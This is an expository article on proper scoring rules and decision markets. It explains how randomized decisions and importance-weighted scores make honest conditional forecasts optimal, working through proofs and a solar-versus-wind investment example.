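# Randomized decisions and importance-weighted scores for conditional forecasts

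## Scoring forecasts when only one action is taken

Before choosing between several actions, a decision maker can ask forecasters what would happen under each. For instance, a company deciding whether to invest in solar or wind energy would like to know the chance of a profit from either. It then invests in one, and nobody learns how the other would have turned out. This makes it hard to pay forecasters for accuracy, because the payment can depend only on the outcome of the action taken, and the forecasts influence which action that is. With randomized decisions and importance-weighted scores, the decision maker leaves the choice partly to chance and adjusts the forecasters' pay for the probability of the action taken, so that an honest forecast earns the most on average. The method combines the statistical theory of scoring forecasts, which began with weather prediction in the 1950s, with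 a proposal from the 1990s to use betting markets to inform decisions.

### Scoring rules

The theory starts with a single uncertain event and no decision. Let Ω be the set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. For tomorrow's weather, the outcomes might be sunny and cloudy. A forecast p gives each outcome ω a probability p(ω), and these probabilities sum to 1. A scoring rule S(p, ω) is a formula that rewards the forecaster based on the forecast and the observed outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the modern condition for such a rule in 1956.

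A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects to earn

Σ q(ω) S(p, ω),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the belief q, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The word "strictly" matters, because a flat fee of $5 is proper: honesty costs the forecaster nothing, but neither does anything else. That example comes from Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, who extended the theory to forecasts that guide decisions. The definitions assume a risk-neutral forecaster, one who cares about the average payment and is indifferent to its spread.

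A linear score pays the forecaster whatever probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It has intuitive appeal, but Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that it encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes there is a 2/3 chance of clouds and a 1/3 chance of sun expects 5/9 from reporting those probabilities, but 2/3 from reporting that clouds are certain.

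The quadratic score corrects for this by deducting an amount that grows with the confidence of the forecast:

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σp²

Here Σp² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. For a forecaster with belief q, the expected score works out as

Σ q(ω) S(p, ω) = 2Σpq − Σp²

= Σq² − Σ(p − q)².

The report affects only the last term, the squared distance between the report and the belief, which is zero only when the report is honest. In the weather example, an honest report now scores 5/9 on average and the claim of certainty scores 1/3. The difference equals the squared distance, (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9.

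The other term, Σq², is an honest forecaster's expected score. With two outcomes, it ranges from 1/2 for a toss-up to 1 for a certainty, so honest forecasters score higher on average on more predictable questions. As long as the question is fixed, this doesn't affect what they report.

Other strictly proper scoring rules work in the same way. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild regularity condition, each comes from a strictly convex function G of the forecast. For the quadratic score, G is Σp². Reporting p selects the tangent to G at p, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of that tangent at the true belief q. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the expected score is highest when p = q. The logarithmic score, log p(ω), comes from a different G, but Chen and colleagues exclude it because it can fall to minus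 infinity. Like Gneiting and Raftery, they treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that most of the more recent literature treats scores as penalties.

### Forecasts that help to choose an action

McCarthy assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that most later work makes the same assumption. A forecast that guides a decision violates it. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic. Suppose the authorities order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 1/2, and suppose a large outbreak always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it. A forecast above 1/2 then prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast allows it, so no single number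 can be right. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two numbers, the chance of a large outbreak with distancing and the chance without it. Here the correct forecast is zero with distancing and one without, whichever course the authorities take.

A conditional forecast is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each available action. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects temperatures separately for each pollution scenario. A conditional forecast can be pictured as a table P with one row per action and one column per outcome. The decision maker chooses an action using a decision rule R, a function from the forecasts received to the probabilities of taking each action. The choice probability R(P, a) is the probability that the rule gives to action a before an action is drawn. An obvious decision rule gives probability 1 to the action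 whose row looks best. A decision rule has full support if it gives every action a positive probability whatever the table contains.

A correct table can exist without the forecaster having a reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues distinguish the rows for actions that have some chance of occurring, which observation can test, from the rows for actions that have none. The forecast itself determines which rows are testable through its effect on the decision rule, so a forecaster may be able to choose which of their own statements are tested.

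### Decision markets

Chen and colleagues consider two arrangements. In the first, a single forecaster submits one table, and the decision maker applies the decision rule to it. In the second, called a decision market, many traders revise a public table in turn, and the decision maker applies the rule to the final version.

It builds on the prediction market, in which traders forecast an event that does not depend on the forecasts. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, the market opens with a forecast p₀ and traders successively replace it with p₁, p₂ and so on. When the outcome ω is in, the trader who posted pᵢ receives a net score, the score of that forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced:

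S(pᵢ, ω) − S(pᵢ₋₁, ω)

If the net score is negative, the trader pays. The trader can't control the second term, so if S is strictly proper, they still maximize their expected net score only by reporting their true belief. Under the quadratic score, a trader who moves the forecast to their own belief q expects to earn the squared distance of the move, Σ(pᵢ₋₁ − q)², so traders expect to earn the most where they think the existing forecast is most wrong.

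This guarantee covers one forecast at a time. A trader who can post several forecasts may profit by first misleading other traders and then correcting the error. Chen and colleagues therefore confine their claims to myopic traders, who consider only the payment for their current forecast.

Hanson had worked on markets for decisions since the 1990s. *Policy Markets*, a short essay which he dated April 1996, describes a market that takes bets on whether the United States will go to war if Bill Clinton wins re-election, and cancels them if he loses. A second market takes bets on war under another president, and cancels them if Clinton wins. The difference between the two prices estimates how the election affects the chance of war. To avoid the paperwork of refunds, Hanson suggested that people trade assets that pay $1 only for a combination of events, such as "Clinton and war". A trader buys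 this asset with a fraction of another asset, which pays $1 if Clinton wins. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless and the trade has no effect.

In 1999, Hanson presented the general scheme, in which each action has its own market and the markets for untaken actions are voided. *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999), a set of slides from an October talk, applies the scheme to gun control and crime, and to whether a firm should replace its chief executive, with the share price as the outcome. Chen and colleagues study markets that use scores instead of traded assets. Wang and Pfeiffer later built a version with traded assets and the same expected payoffs in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021).

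Hanson did not analyze the traders' incentives in his 1999 proposal. He recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he had a different problem in mind from the start, which he calls decision selection bias. It arises when news comes out after traders set a price and the decision maker acts on that news. For example, the price of a firm's shares "if the board dismisses the chief executive" may be low merely because boards tend to dismiss executives when they have bad news. The problem with voided markets that other researchers found later can arise without any news.

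### The solar and wind example

Chen and colleagues use the company choosing between solar and wind to demonstrate the problem. The company will invest in whichever has the higher chance of a profit in the final table. It pays quadratic net scores and voids the market for the option it does not take. One trader has yet to post a forecast.

| | Current forecast of profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
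| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

This trader thinks the market is much too optimistic about solar and right about wind. If the trader reports honestly, the solar figure drops to 1/3, wind looks better, and the company invests in wind. This voids the solar market, where the trader made their only correction. The trader changed nothing in the wind market and so earns 0 whatever happens.

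Suppose instead that the trader lowers solar to 1/3 and also claims that wind has no chance of a profit. The company invests in solar. The false statement about wind costs nothing, because the wind market is now void, while the correction to solar counts. If solar makes a loss, the trader's forecast scores 7/9 and the one it replaced scores 1/9, for a net score of 2/3. If solar makes a profit, the two scores change places and the trader pays 2/3. Since the trader considers a loss twice as likely as a profit, the expected net score is

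(2/3)(2/3) − (1/3)(2/3) = 2/9.

So the trader earns 2/9 on average by lying, compared with 0 for being honest. If the trader's beliefs are right, the company ends up with a 1/3 chance of a profit when it could have had 2/5. It also can't detect the lie afterwards, because it never sees how wind would have done. Any figure for wind below 1/3 has the same effect, so the trader could report 0.3, which would hardly attract notice.

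It does matter that the trader comes last, because a newcomer with the same beliefs could move the wind forecast back to 2/5, and the company would then invest in wind. The newcomer would expect to gain 2 × (2/5)² = 8/25 in the wind market, and the liar would expect to lose the same amount. But every market that closes has a last trader, who can still have this incentive to lie.

A lone forecaster who receives the whole quadratic score, with nothing subtracted, has a similar incentive to lie. If the forecaster reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the forecaster expects a score of (2/5)² + (3/5)² = 0.52. If the forecaster makes the false claim about wind, the company chooses solar, and the expected score is 5/9, or about 0.56. Solar's expected score is higher because its failure is easier to predict. The quadratic score still makes honesty best within the solar row, but the report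 also determines which row is scored. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) places this problem in a wider family of cases where a proper score competes with a stake in a decision that the report influences. The family also includes forecasting contests with a single prize for the winner, where the prize encourages forecasters to report more extreme probabilities.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) first identified the incentive, in the case of a single forecaster. They showed that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, or follows any other deterministic decision rule, no scoring rule makes an honest report of the whole table the only way to maximize the expected score.

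A decision maker who does not need the table can get around this result. Chen and colleagues show that suitable payments can induce a single expert to recommend the best action truthfully, without randomizing the choice. To get honest forecasts in every row, they propose using a decision rule that gives every action a positive probability (full support) and paying an importance-weighted score, which is the ordinary score for the action taken divided by the probability of choosing that action.

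## Proof that dividing by the choice probability rewards honesty

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), proposed the importance-weighted score in answer to a question that two of them had left open: can a decision market give its traders a reason to forecast every action honestly? The construction starts from any strictly proper scoring rule S and any decision rule R with full support. If a single forecaster submits a table P, the decision maker draws action a and the outcome is ω, the forecaster receives

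S(P(a), ω) / R(P, a),

where P(a) is the row of the table for action a. If the action had a 90% chance, the forecaster receives the ordinary score divided by 0.9, which is about 1.1 times as much. If it had a 10% chance, the forecaster receives ten times the ordinary score.

### The proof for one forecaster

Let Q be the table of the forecaster's true beliefs, so that Q(a, ω) is the probability they give to outcome ω if the decision maker takes action a. A forecaster who submits P thinks that action a and outcome ω will occur together with probability R(P, a) Q(a, ω). Their expected payment is therefore

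Σ R(P, a) Q(a, ω) × S(P(a), ω) / R(P, a),

where the sum runs over every action and every outcome. Each term contains the choice probability twice, once as a multiplier and once as a divisor. Full support means that it is never zero, so it cancels:

Σ Q(a, ω) S(P(a), ω).

The terms for action a add up to the expected ordinary score of someone who believes Q(a) and reports P(a). Since S is strictly proper, this sum is highest only when P(a) = Q(a). The forecaster can set each row without changing the terms for the others, so the total is highest only when the forecaster reports every row honestly.

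The report still influences which action the decision maker takes, but the forecaster no longer gains from that influence. If a false statement raises the probability of an action from 10% to 90%, the forecaster becomes nine times as likely to receive the score for that action, and the score becomes one ninth as large. In expectation, the forecaster receives the ordinary score for every row, whatever the decision maker does.

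This removes the lone forecaster's incentive to steer the company toward solar, which is easier to predict. Under the weighted score, an honest forecaster expects 5/9 for the solar row plus 0.52 for the wind row, or about 1.08. Claiming that wind has no chance of profit leaves the expected score for solar unchanged but lowers the one for wind to 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.20, for a total of about 0.76.

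With the quadratic score, reporting a false table again worsens the expected score by the table's squared distance from the forecaster's beliefs, Σ(P − Q)², now summed over all the rows. A false statement about an unlikely action therefore worsens the expected score as much as the same error about a likely one.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant tends to pick certain questions, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The remedy is to give every question some chance and to divide the mark by that chance. Suppose that an exam has two questions, and the assistant grades the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. A student whose answers deserve 6 and 8 points receives either 6 ÷ 3/4 = 8 or 8 ÷ 1/4 = 32. The average is

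(3/4)(8) + (1/4)(32) = 14,

the same as if the assistant had graded both. Any one student's grade may be far from 14, but an extra point earned on either question raises the expected grade by one point. Statisticians use the same division, under the name of inverse propensity weighting, to correct for selection in data.

Students normally have no say in which question the assistant grades, whereas a forecaster's report affects the choice of action. The proof allows for this. It would hold even if the assistant skimmed the exam first and favored the question with the better-looking answer, as long as every question had some chance of being graded and the assistant divided the score by the chance actually used.

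### Solar and wind with a 90% rule

Suppose the company now invests in the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and in the other with probability 0.1. It still pays quadratic net scores, but divides them by the probability of choosing the option it took. As before, the last trader finds solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5, and believes solar should be at 1/3.

An honest trader lowers solar to 1/3 and leaves wind alone. Wind then looks better, so the company invests in solar with probability only 0.1. If it does, the trader's ordinary net score is 2/3 or −2/3, with an average of 2/9, as in the unweighted example. Dividing by 0.1 turns the two scores into 20/3 and −20/3, and the average into 20/9. If the company chooses wind, the trader receives nothing. Overall, the honest trader expects

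0.1 × 20/9 + 0.9 × 0 = 2/9.

Now suppose that the trader lowers solar to 1/3 and also declares wind hopeless. Solar looks better and has a probability of 0.9. The correction to solar is worth 0.9 × (2/9)/0.9 = 2/9, exactly what it was worth to the honest trader. But there is also a 0.1 chance that the company invests in wind and the false claim counts. If wind makes a profit, the claim scores −1 and the forecast it replaced scores 0.28, for a net score of −1.28. If wind makes a loss, the two scores are 1 and 0.68, for a net score of 0.32. The trader really believes that wind has a 2/5 chance of a profit, so the expected net score before weighting is

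0.4 × (−1.28) + 0.6 × 0.32 = −0.32.

Dividing by 0.1 makes this −3.2. The company chooses wind one time in ten, so the false claim lowers the trader's expected score by 0.32. The expected total is 2/9 − 0.32, or about −0.10, so lying has turned an expected gain into an expected loss.

The random choice and the division are both necessary. The table below compares the last trader's expected payment under three arrangements when the trader lowers solar to 1/3. The middle row covers the less obvious lie of putting wind at 0.3.

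| Trader's figure for wind | Better-looking option always, ordinary score | 90% rule, ordinary score | 90% rule, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

Under the 90% rule with ordinary scores, lying still gives the trader a much higher expected score than honesty. The company may now test the claim about wind, but it does so too rarely to offset the trader's gain from a 90% chance of being scored on solar. Honesty gives the highest expected score only when the scores are weighted.

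Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their proof covers any ordinary scoring rule under which an honest forecast of a hard question can score less on average than a slightly false forecast of an easy one. For any such scoring rule, they construct a decision rule with full support under which a false table scores higher on average than the true one. Half the time, the decision rule draws an action from a fixed distribution. The other half, it takes the easy action if the forecast for that action contains a particular error, and a hard action otherwise. The forecaster therefore makes the error to get the easy question. No company would adopt this rule, but it shows that giving every action some chance of being chosen isn't enough to secure honesty.

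### Markets with many traders

In a decision market, the company applies its decision rule to the final table, which most traders have no direct control over. Call that table P. The trader who replaced Pᵢ₋₁ with Pᵢ receives

[S(Pᵢ(a), ω) − S(Pᵢ₋₁(a), ω)] / R(P, a).

Everyone's net score is divided by the same choice probability, which is set after trading ends. An early trader can't know this probability but doesn't need to, as Wang and Pfeiffer point out, because it cancels from their expected payment whatever its value. They only need to trust that the rule has full support.

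An early trader could still try to exploit the fact that their forecast may persuade others, changing the final table and therefore the choice probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore require that an honest forecast in a market have the highest expected net score, even if a dishonest one would have led to a different final table. The weighted score meets this requirement because a trader's expected payment depends only on their beliefs, their own forecast and the forecast it replaced. The company doesn't even have to settle on a decision rule in advance. It can look at the final table, pick any probabilities above zero, draw an action and then score the traders using those probabilities.

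Traders may also expect news to arrive before the market closes. Suppose that a survey of the wind site will show either a 0.7 or a 0.1 chance of a profit, and that a trader considers the two results equally likely. The trader's current estimate is then 0.4. Solar stands at 1/3, so under the 90% rule the company will probably choose wind after a good survey and solar after a bad one. When it does choose wind, the survey will have been good nine times out of ten, and the chance of a profit will average

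0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

With ordinary scores and voided markets for untaken actions, the trader would do best to report 0.64. Hanson calls this distortion decision selection bias. To correct it, the company divides wind's score by 0.9 after a good survey and by 0.1 after a bad one. The two survey results then count equally in the trader's expected payment, so the best report is the honest 0.4.

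Wang and Pfeiffer carry the same division over to a market in traded assets. An ordinary asset would pay $1 if the company takes a certain action and a certain outcome follows. Theirs pays $1 divided by the choice probability. If a trader buys "wind makes a profit" for $0.40 and the company goes on to choose wind with probability 0.1, the asset pays $10 in the event of a profit. A trader who believes that wind has a 2/5 chance of a profit expects

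0.1 × 0.4 × $10 = $0.40,

so the price matches the belief. Traders get no refund if the company chooses solar. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a payout of one over the choice probability is the only one, among payouts that depend on the action alone, that gives every trade the same expected payoff as in the scored version. Since the company sets the probabilities after trading ends, buyers don't know the size of the payout when they buy.

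### The match with separate prediction markets

The expected payment Σ Q(a, ω) S(P(a), ω) equals what a forecaster would expect from a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each action, if someone observed every market's outcome. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that every strictly proper decision market with a differentiable scoring formula has a corresponding set of strictly proper prediction markets. If the existing forecasts are the same in both, any new forecast has the same expected score in both, whatever the trader believes, so a risk-neutral trader would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

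The theorem has to cover more than simple division, because other formulas also work. The general one starts from a strictly convex function G of the whole table, just as ordinary scores come from a convex function of a single forecast. If G is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the table, a lone forecaster receives

2P(a, ω) / R(P, a) − ΣP²,

where the sum runs over all the rows. Here the company divides only the part that depends on the action and the outcome. The deduction is the same whatever happens, so it needs no correction. The expected payment comes to 2ΣPQ − ΣP², exactly what the weighted quadratic score gives, though the individual payments differ.

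The decision market matches the separate markets only in its average payments. In separate markets, the honest trader in the solar example would gain or lose 2/3 every time, whereas in the decision market the same trader neither gains nor loses nine times out of ten, and otherwise gains or loses 20/3. Nobody could actually run the separate markets, because they would require the outcomes of actions that the company never took.

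Michael Ruberry, one of the four authors, came to see the theory as being about more than decisions. In *Prediction Markets* (Ruberry, 2013), he suggests that a decision market can be viewed as a prediction market whose organizer observes only part of the future, chooses which part to observe, and cares about what happens there. The weighted score corrects for the partial observation.

### Assumptions behind the result

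The proof applies to risk-neutral forecasters. Someone who dislikes risk may not value a one-in-ten chance of ±20/3 the same as a certain ±2/3. The later calculations of payment size address this problem.

Forecasters must also have no stake in which action the decision maker takes. Ruberry gives the example of solar lobbyists, who may accept a lower score if a lie gets solar chosen. It can take very little to tempt them. In the example above, the trader can make solar look better by reporting a figure for wind just under 1/3 instead of 2/5. The expected cost is only

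2 × (2/5 − 1/3)² = 2/225,

or about 0.009, and the lie raises solar's chance from 0.1 to 0.9. It pays if having solar chosen is worth more than about 0.011 to the trader, which is a twentieth of what they expect to earn from an honest correction. Small lies are cheap under any smooth scoring rule, because the expected score is nearly flat around the honest report. A small lie is also all it takes when two options look similar. The company can make lying more expensive by multiplying every payment by a constant, but then it also pays more for honest forecasts.

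The computer scientist Craig Boutilier studies forecasters of this kind in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). He proposes compensating the forecaster when the decision maker takes an action the forecaster likes less, so that the forecaster no longer minds which action is taken. This requires some knowledge of how much the forecaster cares. His model also leaves out the difficulty that the weighted score addresses, because the predicted event doesn't depend on the action. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the action affects the outcome but the forecasters have no preferences between actions, whereas the solar lobbyist has a preference and also predicts an outcome that depends on the action.

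A third assumption is that the company divides by the true choice probability. Suppose it announces the 90% rule but always takes the better-looking option. An honest trader then earns nothing, because the company always chooses wind. A trader who declares wind hopeless is always scored on solar and expects (2/9)/0.9, or about 0.25. Once traders suspect this, they again have an incentive to lie. An error in the stated probability does harm when its size depends on the forecasts. If the true probability of an action is instead always half the stated one, whatever the traders report, that action's row counts for half as much and honesty remains best.

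A company that randomizes its own decisions knows the probabilities exactly. They are harder to obtain when someone else acts on the forecasts, as when a government responds to a forecaster's published advice. Boeken and colleagues observe that whoever pays the forecaster must then know the probabilities of the government's responses or estimate them without bias, and they say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimator exists.

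The draw must be independent of anything else that affects the outcome, even if the stated probabilities match how often the company takes each action. In the wind site example, suppose the company keeps the survey result to itself. It announces an even chance for each option but secretly chooses wind exactly when the survey is good. It still chooses wind half the time, as announced, but the chance of a profit is 0.7 whenever it does. The weighted score therefore rewards a forecast of 0.7 when the trader's honest estimate is 0.4. The company may use what it knows to set the probabilities, as long as it divides by the probabilities it set, but not to override the draw.

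The proof also requires that forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of action. If a gloomy public forecast scares off a wind project's lenders, the trader's report changes wind's prospects directly. The table Q then changes with the report, and the proof fails. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that experts can influence the future only through the decision. They also assume that experts already hold their beliefs, so they don't address whether the payments would cover the cost of research.

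Finally, the result holds only for myopic traders, as it does in ordinary prediction markets.

### Traders who plan ahead

Markets are attractive mainly because they might combine what many people know into one forecast, but honest reporting by short-sighted traders doesn't prove that they will. Economists have studied this question for ordinary prediction markets as a game in which each trader has some private information and the traders take turns in a known order. Chen and colleagues' summary of this work says that if the traders are short-sighted, the market price comes to reflect everything they know. The summary also includes Michael Ostrovsky's 2012 proof that the same happens with traders who plan ahead, as the number of rounds grows without limit. His proof covers every equilibrium in which the traders respond optimally to one another and draw rational conclusions from one another's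 trades.

Both results extend to decision markets with weighted scores, provided that traders can't infer anything about one action from what they know about the others. A decision market then gives traders the same incentives as a set of independent prediction markets. But information about different actions often overlaps. For example, an expert may learn that electricity prices will fall, which is bad for both solar and wind, so a trade on solar can reveal something about wind. Chen and colleagues leave open when a market with overlapping information combines everything the traders know.

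Later accounts differ on how much follows from this. Wang and Pfeiffer write that the findings on strategic traders in prediction markets also apply to decision markets, without stating any condition about overlapping information. Ruberry writes that it isn't clear whether strictly proper decision markets will pool information at all. Ruberry's more cautious reading fits the theorems better. The weighting preserves the expected payments exactly, so traders who plan ahead gain no new way to profit from steering the decision. But they can still bluff one another about the facts, and the existing proofs that bluffing eventually gives way to the truth don't cover several linked questions at once.

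## Proof that no action can be ruled out

A company that follows the 90% rule sometimes invests in the option it considers worse. It might try to avoid the worst of these investments by dropping any option that looks hopeless. Suppose it follows the 90% rule unless the final table gives one option less than a 10% chance of a profit, in which case it always takes the other. The last trader in the solar and wind example believes that only the solar figure is wrong. If this trader lowers solar to 1/3 and wind to below 10%, the company invests in solar for certain. Under the plain 90% rule, the false claim about wind lowered the trader's expected score by 0.32. Under the new rule, the trader's expected score is 2/9 with or without the false claim, because making the claim stops the company from investing in wind, so the claim is never tested.

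The weighted score no longer gives this trader a reason to be honest about wind. Chen and colleagues prove that changing the score can't solve the problem, because a decision market can be strictly proper only if its decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability.

### Beliefs about an action that nobody will take

The proof is short. Suppose that some final table leads the company to give wind a choice probability of zero. Take two traders who agree about solar but disagree about wind: one thinks it has a 2/5 chance of a profit, the other 9/10. Each trader's expected payment is a sum over actions and outcomes,

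Σ R(a) Q(a, ω) × (payment for action a and outcome ω),

where R(a) is the choice probability and Q is the trader's table of beliefs. R(a) is zero for wind, so the wind terms vanish whatever the payments are. The remaining terms contain only beliefs about solar, which the two traders share. Any given report therefore has the same expected payment for both of them. If 2/5 is the uniquely best report on wind for the first trader, it is also the uniquely best report for the second, who believes 9/10. No score can make honesty uniquely best for both.

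The argument applies to almost any score. Chen and colleagues allow the score to depend on the forecast, the action taken, the outcome and the whole list of choice probabilities. Their definition of strict properness requires honesty to be best whatever the final table is, so strict properness fails if even one final table excludes an action.

Othman and Sandholm had already shown that deterministic decision rules can't be strictly proper. The later theorem also covers rules that usually randomize but make exceptions. The company can still make the probability of a bad action as small as it likes, but it must then make larger payments when it takes that action. If it will never build a coal plant, it can leave coal out of the table. But it can't rule out coal and also reward honest forecasts of how a coal plant would have done.

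### The formula for every strictly proper score

Full support isn't sufficient by itself, since the 90% rule with ordinary scores still rewarded lying. Chen and colleagues go on to describe all the scores that work. Let P be a trader's forecast and R(a) the probability with which the company chose the action it took. A decision rule and a score are strictly proper together if and only if the rule has full support and the score has the form

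S = G(P) − G′ : P + G′(a, ω) / R(a),

where G is a strictly convex function.

For a whole table of beliefs, G gives the amount that an honest forecaster with those beliefs expects to earn. G′ is a table of slopes with the same rows and columns as P. The entry G′(a, ω) is the rate at which G rises as the probability in that cell rises. The slopes describe a plane that touches G at P and lies below it elsewhere. Where G has a kink, several planes do this, and the designer may use any of them. Each such table of slopes is a subgradient. The colon in G′ : P means multiplying the matching cells of the two tables and adding the results, which gives a single number.

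The first two terms of the formula make up an amount that doesn't depend on the action or the outcome, so only the last term needs the division.

To see that the formula works, take a forecaster who believes Q and reports P. They receive the flat amount for certain. In the last term, the choice probability cancels, as it did for the simple weighted score, which leaves G′ : Q. The expected payment is

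G(P) + G′ : (Q − P).

This is the height at Q of the plane that touches G at P. As with the tangents for ordinary scores, it reaches its highest value, G(Q), only when P = Q.

The other half of the proof starts with any strictly proper score and recovers G from it. For each possible report, the graph of the expected payment against the forecaster's beliefs is a plane, because the expected payment is a sum of payments weighted by those beliefs. Only an honest report maximizes the expected payment, so the highest plane above any belief Q is the one for the report Q. Let G be the height of the highest plane at each point. A surface formed this way is always convex, and this one is strictly convex because each plane touches it at only one point. The slopes of each plane are R(a) × S, the choice probability times the payment. With these slopes as G′, the flat amount is zero and the last term is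 S, so every strictly proper score fits the formula.

Two scores with the same G can give different payments, as happens with the weighted quadratic score and the variant that divides only part of the score. Their slopes differ by a constant within each row, which doesn't change the expected payment because the probabilities in a row sum to 1. The table below shows what each score pays for a forecast of 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind when the company chooses wind.

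| Choice probability of wind | Weighted score: profit, loss | Partly divided score: profit, loss | Difference between profit and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31, 0.76 | −0.19, 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 2.80, 6.80 | 6.92, 10.92 | 4.00 |

The payments differ, but the gap between the payment for a profit and the payment for a loss is the same under both scores. It is also nine times as large when the choice probability is one ninth as large. Every strictly proper score for a market has to behave in this way. Suppose a trader leaves their report unchanged but comes to think a wind profit more likely, by 0.01. Their expected payment changes by

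0.01 × R(a) × (payment for a profit − payment for a loss).

Traders can alter the choice probabilities by influencing one another, so the expected payment must not depend on those probabilities, whatever the trader believes. Changes in the expected payment can't depend on them either, so the payment gap times R(a), the probability of choosing action a, must stay constant. The gap must therefore grow as 1/R(a). It grows without limit as R(a) approaches zero, and at zero no finite payment is large enough.

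### Exploration with undivided scores

An undivided score has the same gap at every choice probability, so it doesn't fit the formula however much the company explores. Boeken and colleagues give an example with one forecaster and two actions. The event has a 1/2 chance under the first action and a 1/4 chance under the second. The second action is easier to forecast, meaning that a correct forecast has a smaller average error.

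The example uses the Brier score in the form −(f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero. A correct forecast has an expected score of −0.25 for the hard action and −0.1875 for the easy one.

The decision maker follows a fixed policy two thirds of the time. It takes the easy action if the forecast is at most 0.4 for the hard action and at least 0.4 for the easy one, and otherwise takes the hard action. The remaining third of the time, it chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. The action the policy favors therefore has probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and the other has probability 1/6.

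An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and 0.25. The policy then favors the hard action, and the forecaster expects

(5/6)(−0.25) + (1/6)(−0.1875) ≈ −0.24.

If the forecaster instead reports 0.4 for both, the policy favors the easy action. Each forecast is now wrong, which lowers the expected scores to −0.26 for the hard action and −0.21 for the easy one. But the total improves:

(1/6)(−0.26) + (5/6)(−0.21) ≈ −0.22.

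(Boeken and colleagues enter −0.25 instead of −0.26 in this sum, which makes no difference to the rounded total.)

The lie moves two thirds of the probability from the hard question to the easy one, which gains the forecaster about 0.042, and the forecaster loses only about 0.020 from the two errors. In the solar and wind example, the trader lied about an option that the company would then rarely choose. This forecaster also misstates the action that the decision maker will take five times out of six, so testing a claim often isn't enough to make the forecaster report it honestly.

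In this case, honesty would have the higher expected score if the decision maker explored more, by tossing the coin more than about 71% of the time. But no amount of exploration short of a completely random choice is enough for every policy. Suppose the policy switched to the easy action as soon as the forecast for that action reached 0.26. The forecaster would then need to exaggerate by only 0.01, and lying would have the higher expected score even with 99% exploration.

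Dividing by the choice probabilities reverses the ranking in the original example:

- Honest report: −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375
- Report of 0.4 for both: −0.26 − 0.21 = −0.47

The difference is 0.0325, the sum of the squared errors, 0.1² + 0.15². Without exploration, the action taken has probability 1, so dividing by that probability changes nothing. The honest forecaster then expects a score of −0.25, and the dishonest one expects −0.21.

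### The exception for a single expert

The necessity proof held the choice probabilities fixed and varied the trader's report. This is right for a market, where honesty has to be best under any final table. But a lone expert's report is itself the final table, so an expert who thinks wind would do well can restore its positive probability of being chosen by forecasting honestly. There may therefore be a narrow exception for a lone expert.

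An example comes from Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, where the general formula first appeared. The decision maker chooses each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, the company invests in solar with probability 5/11 and in wind with probability 6/11. If the expert reports zero for wind, the company never chooses it. Whichever action the company takes, the expert receives

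2Σp − Σp² after a success, and

−Σp² after a failure,

where p runs over the forecast chances of success for all the actions.

An honest expert who believes the probabilities are 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind expects a score of (1/3)² + (2/5)² ≈ 0.27. If this expert declares wind hopeless, the company always chooses solar, and the expected score falls to (1/3)² ≈ 0.11. Although the company will never test the lie, it lowers the expected score by 0.16, the square of the error on wind, because the expert loses any chance to score on wind.

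In the general formula, G is here the sum of the squared chances of success, so the slope for a success with wind is twice wind's forecast. If that forecast shrinks toward zero, the slope and the choice probability shrink in proportion, so their ratio stays finite, and so do the payments. Chen and colleagues show that this is the only way to make an exception. A score is strictly proper for a single expert if and only if it follows the formula and every slope in an action's row is zero whenever that action has zero probability.

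Under this condition, for any given forecasts about the other actions, at most one forecast for wind can rule it out. If all the slopes for wind are zero at some table, then changing only the wind forecast can't lower G, and a strictly convex G has only one lowest point along such changes. That point is the wind forecast with the lowest expected payment for an honest expert. In the example, it is a zero chance of success. With a different G it could be exactly 1/2, but it could never be a whole range of forecasts, such as everything below 10%.

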